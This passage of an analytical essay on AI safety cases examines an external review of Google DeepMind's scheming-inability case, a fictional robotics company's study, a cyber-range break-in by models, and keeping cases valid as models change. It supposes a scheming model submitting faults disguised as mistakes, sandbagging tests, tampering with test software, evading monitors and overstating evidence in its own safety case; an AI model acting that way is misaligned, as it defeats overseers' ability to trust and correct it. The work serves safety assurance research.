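### Severe harm without great stealth

The most important objection is to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth, and the reviewers offer two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a powerful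 system and the ordinary checks failed.

The CrowdStrike outage is a stronger example than Knight Capital's loss, which was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The outage meets that threshold and contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But it was an accident, and Phuong and colleagues were mainly concerned with a model that does harm deliberately and covertly. To use the outage against their argument about such a model, a critic has to add that a scheming model could submit a similar fault on purpose and pass it off as a mistake. This would take some concealment, but probably not the skill of the best human saboteurs.

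The reviewers also examined the support for the premise. Google DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the comparison with employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, with no worked examples. It had labelled its evidence on situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two sources. One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but doesn't say how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers reward it.

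In one of the reviewers' scenarios for severe harm, an engineer mistakenly gives a coding agent broad permissions, and the agent changes the settings of a live service. The change passes automatic checks and a colleague approves it. Under normal variations in load, it then causes a failure across Google's cloud services, cutting off hospitals and airlines that depend on them. The scenario requires only that the model can write and modify code, and the reviewers rate it moderately plausible.

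They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks *both* abilities. The argument would then be

H implies (S or A)

not S and not A

therefore not H.

The first premise is now easier to defend because it allows for a model that does harm with only one of the two abilities. The second is harder to defend because good awareness results can no longer make up for the mixed stealth results. The repair still doesn't address the engineer's mistake, in which the model needs neither ability.

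A top-down check would have shown that the premise lacked evidence, since every branch has to end in evidence. It might not have produced a counter-example, because people usually find those by asking how a claim could be false. Whether it did would depend largely on how the top claim was first split. Phuong and colleagues began with the abilities that a scheming model would need. An author who began with a list of hazards, as safety engineers normally do, would probably have included a faulty software update and then had to explain how stealth was relevant to it.

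### What the tests supported

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words rather than numbers.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than humans | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
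| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The claims about how the model performed in the tests have moderate support, but the claims about what it could do in use have only weak support. The same gap separates "M failed all 40 tasks" from "M cannot get past the access controls".

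Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to Google DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it without being bad at stealth. The model had solved the remaining two, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, the model tried to influence people's decisions, which may depend more on persuasion than on stealth.

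Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it couldn't complete a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They also pointed out that a model could understand its situation and still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they couldn't detect awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

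Grouping the tests this way also changes what the successes mean. According to the technical report, the test with the 42% success rate required configuration changes, so it seems to be one of the nine. If all nine measure the same ability, the model evidently had that ability to some extent but used it unreliably, since it failed the other tests.

The reviewers chose not to publish numerical measures of confirmation because they thought the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped too much, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the tests from different angles, but they said its outputs "were not directly useful". This is only one trial, but it supports using such measures to prompt questions rather than as a score.

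A top-down check that followed the rules of Assurance 2.0 would have exposed the missing step between the test results and the claims about use. Somebody had to read the nine tests closely to notice that they were nearly the same, and an author could do that with either method.

The reviewers didn't rate their confidence in the top claim because they had already rejected the argument for it. The argument wasn't logically sound, and its defeaters were still open. Google DeepMind hadn't estimated the risk from the defeaters it listed or given a reason why that risk was acceptable.

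### The three counter-cases

A counter-case is usually an argument for the opposite of the top claim. In their three counter-cases, the reviewers argue only that the published case doesn't justify its conclusion, and don't try to show that severe harm will occur.

The first is about the tests and has six parts. The reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough, because the developer needs every required step to hold. The first part is that Google DeepMind had no evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. Others are that behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that chose not to act on it, and that nobody argued that such tests are enough for a claim this serious. One of the six is the black-box argument described earlier.

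This counter-case is a persuasive objection to the claim "could not cause severe harm", but no frontier developer could meet all its demands. The reviewers count the lack of a *proof* that the model wasn't sandbagging as a gap, and the auditing game described earlier shows that even detecting sandbagging is hard. They concede that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to Google DeepMind. The sensible response would be to weaken the top claim and rely less on the tests.

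The second counter-case is that the argument relied on human oversight without describing it or showing that it works as well for AI as for employees. It builds on defeaters that Phuong and colleagues had listed themselves, so a careful author starting from the top claim could have written much of it.

The third counter-case adds the most. It argues that a developer can't justify deploying a potentially dangerous system by testing the product alone, and gives four ways in which a case like that can fail:

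- The company updates the model, and the results for the old version no longer apply.
- The testing software is faulty, or the model has tampered with it.
- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken the safeguards.
- The people responsible for safety lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

A top-down author who worked only within Google DeepMind's two branches would probably have missed most of these concerns, because neither branch leads naturally to them. An author who split the case by stage of development, as Feakins and colleagues do, would have had a place for them. The reviewers drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and that experience may have mattered more than the search for defeaters.

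### The robotics company

Barrett and Robin Bloomfield returned to the case with a new team in the August 2026 study of RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company. They asked whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made component of its own safety case, as engineers use safety documents from a part's supplier. Four people worked on the study for twelve weeks, with support from Barrett and Bloomfield.

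The study found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, because its claim was about deployment inside Google and a customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it. Since the case depended on that oversight, the study suggests that it was really a control case and not an inability case, one of the points that the April reviewers had noticed early and then dropped. RobotCorp also needed protection against much smaller harms. Its threshold was a loss of $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty, so the April threshold for losses was a hundred times too high. The case also still had unresolved defeaters.

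Barrett and colleagues kept the inability argument as one of three supports for the claim about harm through RobotCorp's robot software, alongside physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. RobotCorp's top claim was that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team divided this equally between harm with and without human malice, then divided the half without malice equally between scheming and mistakes, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The April reviewers had criticised Google DeepMind for setting no numerical target. RobotCorp's case set one, but the team listed as an open defeater that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure.

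The team's table lists eighteen defeaters. One no longer applied, because the team had replaced the assumption it targeted, and the other seventeen remained unresolved. Eleven concerned inability, including the concern that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The team saw "a strong case for removing" the inability part of the argument and expected to leave it out of the next version.

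Removing the argument seems right and would make the case more honest, but it wouldn't finish the case or make the robots safer. Six defeaters would remain unresolved, three of them rated high in severity. The 1 in 40,000 figure would then depend entirely on the other two legs, but the team hadn't yet gathered the evidence for the code checks and had only outlined the argument about physical limits.

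The team also changed the question from whether RobotCorp should deploy a coding agent for general use to whether it should pay for more safety controls and evidence, leaving deployment for later. The team limited the agent to the product development team as well. Finding defeaters was useful even though nobody refuted them, because it led the company to stop trying to defend a plan that the evidence couldn't support.

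### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Barrett and colleagues ran the August study mainly to find out whether a company can check that the person approving a deployment understands the safety case. They worry that developers now produce safety cases quickly and with help from AI, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone has understood the risks.

They divide what the decision-maker has to understand into the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering that decision rather than an alternative. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what a change would do, challenge it and revise it. In one proposed test, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. In another, the decision-maker predicts which claims would fail if the developer updated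 the model halfway through the deployment.

The decision-maker also keeps a list of things they don't understand, and records whether the decision depends on each one. Someone approving M might not know how the grading script works, but could rely on a colleague who does if they record why they trust that colleague. If nobody can explain why M's test results should apply to the real network, the company shouldn't go ahead based on those results.

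The team also looked for simplifications that are false but accurate enough for the decision. It examined four from Google DeepMind's argument, such as treating a model's stealth as equivalent to a person's, and accepted none. This search also turned up defeaters, because arguments are likely to go wrong where they simplify. Nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has memorised it.

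### How far the findings generalise

The reviewers examined one safety case and couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research. Google's document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, and the technical report lists the stealth and awareness tests among evaluations that inform release decisions. But the table of contents of Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework labels its approach to misalignment "exploratory", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the same word two months later. The tests probably informed the release even if the written argument did not. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research paper.

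Bloomfield, who developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby, helped to plan and write the review, so it isn't an independent test of the method. Nobody gave the same case to a second team with a different method, and the first reading suggests that experienced people would have found many of the faults without Assurance 2.0. The reviewers' independence from Google DeepMind and their brief to attack the case may explain as much of the result as Assurance 2.0 does.

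The reviewers' lack of contact with Google DeepMind affected their findings and how much work they had to do. Some of what they called missing may exist inside the company. They say with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for a system model and an analysis of the routes to harm, instead of building their own. They still see some benefit in doing that work themselves, because it stops the developer's view of the risks from shaping theirs.

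Four person-months is little work for a decision about a widely used model, but three calendar months is a long time to wait for a review. Phuong and colleagues limited their case to the model's immediate successors within four months, so a review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to act on it. For M, whose whole deployment lasts three months, the reviewers would have to start while the company was still writing its case, or work full time.

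Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply. Version 3.1 of its framework, released days before the review, added a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, levels of this kind are for harm that is "significant but not severe", and reaching one triggers a risk assessment and mitigation. The company had seen a draft of the review, but there is no evidence that the draft influenced the addition of the new level.

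A fairer test of the method would give one safety case to two outside teams with similar experience and the same amount of time. One would check the argument from the top down, and the other would search for defeaters. Someone who didn't know which team had found each fault could then judge which faults mattered. Based on the effort this review took, the experiment would take about eight person-months.

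## Keeping an argument valid as the model and its uses change

Outsiders spent three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case, and a developer can easily replace a model in that time. Suppose M's three months are nearly over and the company wants to continue with a successor, M2. The company's engineers then discover that M2 can invent new ways into a well-defended network, an ability that nobody had listed. The 40 access-control tasks covered only known techniques.

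### The Zero Energy result

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) documents a jump of this kind. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, nobody had planted a weakness for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, AISI had reported that a model had completed a much easier network attack for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts.

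Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the task. The models started without login details and had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The test conditions affect what the result means for a model like M:

| Condition | Relevance to M |
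|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Suits an inability claim, which is about what a model can do without restrictions |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI system responded to the attack | Leaves open whether monitoring would stop M |
| A setup error let the models pose as machines inside the network | Weakens the result for outside attackers, but M already works inside the company's network |
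| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Offers fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | M's real controls may be stronger |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also need careful interpretation. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol also belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the gap may reflect the difference in product line rather than generation.

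Even so, the result is a reason not to carry inability claims over from one model to the next. If a model can do something, its successor usually can too, because developers seldom set out to remove useful abilities, but a model's failure is much weaker evidence that its successor will fail. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A developer who tested Sol in July and assumed that models from the next four months would also fail would have been wrong, even if the test was sound.

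Confidence can disappear quickly over several updates. In the earlier example, M's failed test raised the probability that it lacked a dangerous ability from 0.70 to 0.96. If each later update has a 10% chance of adding the ability, then after three updates without new tests

0.96 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.70,

and the company is back where it started.

### How each argument responds to the discovery

With a decomposed case, its author has to find out which claim failed. The claim that M cannot get past the access controls rested on the test report and on side claims about the test copy, the difficulty of the tasks and the effort to draw out M's full ability. The case also specified one version of M, so strictly it never covered M2.

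A good first step is to test whether the old M can carry out the new kind of attack. If it can, the testers missed the ability, a side claim was already false when M was approved, and the company has to investigate what M did during its three months. If M fails despite a serious effort to help it succeed, the approval may have been sound, and the company needs a new argument for M2. The company can run this test only if it kept a copy of M.

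The author then works upward from the failed claim to the claim about M's commands and the top claim, both of which lose their support. Related problems on other branches are harder to find. A model that invents attacks might also write flaws that reviewers don't recognise, but the tree connects the claim about commands to the claim about code only if somebody wrote down an assumption the two claims share.

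A defeater record can change much sooner. When an engineer adds the doubt "M2 can devise attacks that the tasks didn't cover", the top claim becomes unsupported under the rules of Assurance 2.0, even before anyone investigates. In an eliminative case, the same doubt changes a count of 8|8 to 8|9.

Risks that the company has accepted are easier to miss. It had accepted the doubt about scripts on engineers' laptops as minor because those scripts couldn't reach important data. M2 might be able to use a laptop to get into the rest of the network, so the doubt may now be significant. But the diagram still counts it as false, and the rules for spreading doubt don't reopen an accepted risk when the reason for accepting it no longer holds. Somebody has to reread every accepted risk, which is easier if each record includes what should prompt another review.

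An evidence-led report changes at its next edition, which under Anthropic's policy could be up to six months away unless M2 is risky enough to require a separate analysis. Until then, the published judgement stays the same and readers can't tell that anyone doubts it. But the authors reconsider the overall risk when they revise the report, so they may notice the problem with M2's code sooner than someone repairing a single branch.

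In a multi-leg case, the inability leg fails immediately, and so do the safeguards and monitoring legs if the company tested those measures only against known attacks. The trustworthiness leg could survive a new ability in M, but it doesn't automatically apply to M2, because the company ran the behaviour tests on M. Replacing the model is therefore a shared cause of failure for every leg that relies on tests of the old one.

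### Validity periods and triggers

All of these responses begin only when somebody notices and reports the ability. A developer can prepare by setting a *validity period*, after which the case lapses unless it is renewed, and *triggers*, which are events that reopen the case early. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends triggers such as model updates, jumps in ability, wider deployment and new information about threats. It also recommends stating the model version, setting and level of ability beyond which the case no longer holds. Google DeepMind hadn't tied its four-month limit to any measurable criterion.

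The reviewers' more basic concern is that developers are deliberately building many of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. An agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work alone. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception requires understanding what other people believe, which is useful even in ordinary chat. Developers' work on these abilities could make the case's premise false while the case is still in force, so the reviewers conclude that the case should specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. M's company has the same conflict, because it wants M2 to be better at finding faults in software, a skill that is also useful to an attacker.

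Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed for growth by using *alert thresholds*. If a model stayed below the threshold, the company assumed that models developed before the next regular tests would stay below the critical level. Let a be the alert threshold, d the critical level and g the largest growth between two rounds of tests. A model just below a in one round could get close to a + g before the next, so the assumption is safe only if

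a + g ≤ d.

The difficulty is choosing g. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise from 15% to 38%. A company that had put the critical level at 50% and expected growth of 10 percentage points would have set the alert at 40%, which neither model reached. Allowing for another rise of 23 points would put the alert at 27%, which GPT-6 Astra had already passed. The Zero Energy result offers less warning of this kind, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the result doesn't show how close it was to succeeding.

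Barrett and colleagues tie their fictional robotics company's claim to a model version, a scaffold and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but can't merge it into the product until the agent has passed the tests again. The company therefore keeps the claim current during the three months instead of assuming that nothing will change. Barrett and colleagues compare this to the obligations that two safety standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, impose when someone modifies a system.

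This is a good rule because a late review makes the agent less useful without making the deployment more dangerous. But it covers only changes that the company makes. An engineer might discover a prompt that lets M do much more while its version, scaffold and permissions stay the same. M's case therefore also needs to be reviewed after such discoveries, including those other people make about similar models. The Zero Energy result, for example, should have prompted a review of any case that relied on a comparable model being unable to break into networks.

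### Dynamic safety cases

Buhl and colleagues listed, as a question for further research, when and how to update a safety case after deployment. One proposal is a *dynamic safety case*, which people or software keep updating as new evidence arrives. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues, and Cârlan and colleagues applied it to frontier AI in 2024. One version uses counts of events during operation to update the probabilities in the case, then carries the new values through the safety argument.

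An example shows what can go wrong when the model changes. Suppose the company's limit is one attempt to get past the access controls per 1,000 sessions. It starts with an estimate worth one attempt in 2,000 sessions, and M then completes 5,000 sessions without an attempt, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 7,000. M2 replaces M and makes 4 attempts in its first 1,000 sessions. If the software simply continues the count,

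(1 + 4) / (7,000 + 1,000) = 1 in 1,600,

which is within the limit. If it goes back to the original estimate when M2 arrives,

(1 + 4) / (2,000 + 1,000) = 1 in 600,

which is over the limit. M's good record has hidden M2's bad one.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) avoids this by not allowing evidence to transfer between deployments. That is safe, but the company would have to test M2 from the beginning. It still seems the better default for a new model, and the company could make exceptions for evidence about things that haven't changed, such as the design of its network.

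Other researchers try to limit how much of a case needs revision. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of a case that an update affects and uses cost labels to help decide which evidence to regenerate first. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets its *interface contract*, the agreed terms on which it works with other components. Local checks could work well for the server that monitors M, but they are less useful for M itself, because M2 could accept the same requests and return the same kinds of output yet be far more capable.

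*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes further practical obstacles. Live systems produce too much evidence to process easily, revising an argument automatically is computationally complex, and there are no common standards for doing it.

Even with better tools, a dynamic case could miss the new ability. Software that tracks the case's existing claims can lower confidence in "M stays within its access controls", but it has no measure for an ability that nobody listed. Some frameworks include monitors for unforeseen problems, which might detect that M2 was behaving unusually, but a person would probably still have to work out which claims that behaviour undermined.

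### From design to retirement

Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a model's whole life, not just its deployment. They object to giving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, its own safety case, because that would separate decisions that affect one another.

Their example shows how hard this is when abilities come from data. They trace a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its pretraining data, and concede that there is too much data for developers to design it out completely. The developer reduces the risk with later training and guardrails, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

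If M2's ability to invent attacks came from general training in coding and reasoning, nobody decided to create it, so there may be no design decision for a safety case to examine. M2's developers might not know the ability exists until they see M2 use it. This undermines Feakins and colleagues' comparison with aircraft engines, whose designers can explain which parts produce the thrust.

A weaker form of the life-cycle argument still holds. Training records can help show when an ability appeared, if the developer saved and tested copies of the model during training, though they can't prove that an ability is absent. If M2 became much better at inventing attacks during extra training on code, the company should expect more of the same training to strengthen that ability further. Testing the saved copies could also let the company find the ability before M2 has access to anything important.

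Feakins and colleagues also argue that a safe organisation may matter more as models become more capable. Unforeseen abilities are a reason to agree, because when one appears, the company depends on its staff to notice the problem and on its managers to act.

The argument is most convincing for the period after approval. When M's three months end, someone has to withdraw its permissions, decide whether to keep a copy for comparison, and take responsibility for flaws in code that is still in use. An author who sees the safety case only as a way to get M approved could easily leave out these tasks.

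### Revision and release schedules

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Developing it took longer than the four months between GPT-5.6 Sol's release and GPT-6.2 Astra's system card. Rerunning an existing test takes much less time and money than designing a harder one. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so twelve would cost about $2,000.

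M's company could therefore rerun its tests automatically after every update and leave the slower work of rethinking the argument to people. The reruns would detect growth in the abilities that the tests cover, but people would still have to look for new abilities. If a full review takes three months and the company updates M every month, M will be three versions ahead by the time the review ends. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case expect developers under commercial pressure to want a faster process but leave open whether one is possible.

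The company could start using each version before its full review is finished, but with fewer permissions. M2 could suggest code, for example, but not run commands on the company's network. Engineers who want M2's full abilities would then have a reason to help finish the review, but also to press for a weaker one, so someone outside the project should decide when to restore the permissions.

### Whether people still understand the case

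Automation could speed up the argument's revision too, but might leave people with a document they don't understand. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and people who manage its changes. With AI agents, changes may come too fast for people to update the case by hand, and AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence. The paper recommends that cases track changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate a claim.

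Language models can also review a case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turns review criteria into rules and prompts for them, but concludes that a human must stay involved. That condition is too easy to meet if the human only has to approve what the software proposes. After fifty automatic revisions, an executive could see that the top claim was still marked "true" but be unable to explain why.

Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether a decision-maker can predict which claims a model update would undermine. If the executive could pass this test when approving M but not after the fifty revisions, their understanding has not kept up with the changes to the case. The company should then stop expanding M's use until the executive understands the current version.

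Letting the model help maintain its own safety case adds a further risk. The robotics company's safety case counts the agent's own tests, code comments and descriptions of changes as evidence only if somebody independently confirms their content. It also includes a claim that the agent has no access to the safety case or the review process. One open doubt is that only a policy currently keeps the agent out. Another is that the agent could influence the safety case by leaving out hazards or overstating the evidence.

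M is a coding assistant, so the company's engineers might well ask it to write the scripts that update M's safety case. The company should forbid this and enforce the rule through M's permissions. The company could still let other software automatically change a claim from "true" to "unsupported", but require a named person to explain why before changing it back. False alarms would sometimes interrupt M's work, but software alone could never change a claim back to "true".
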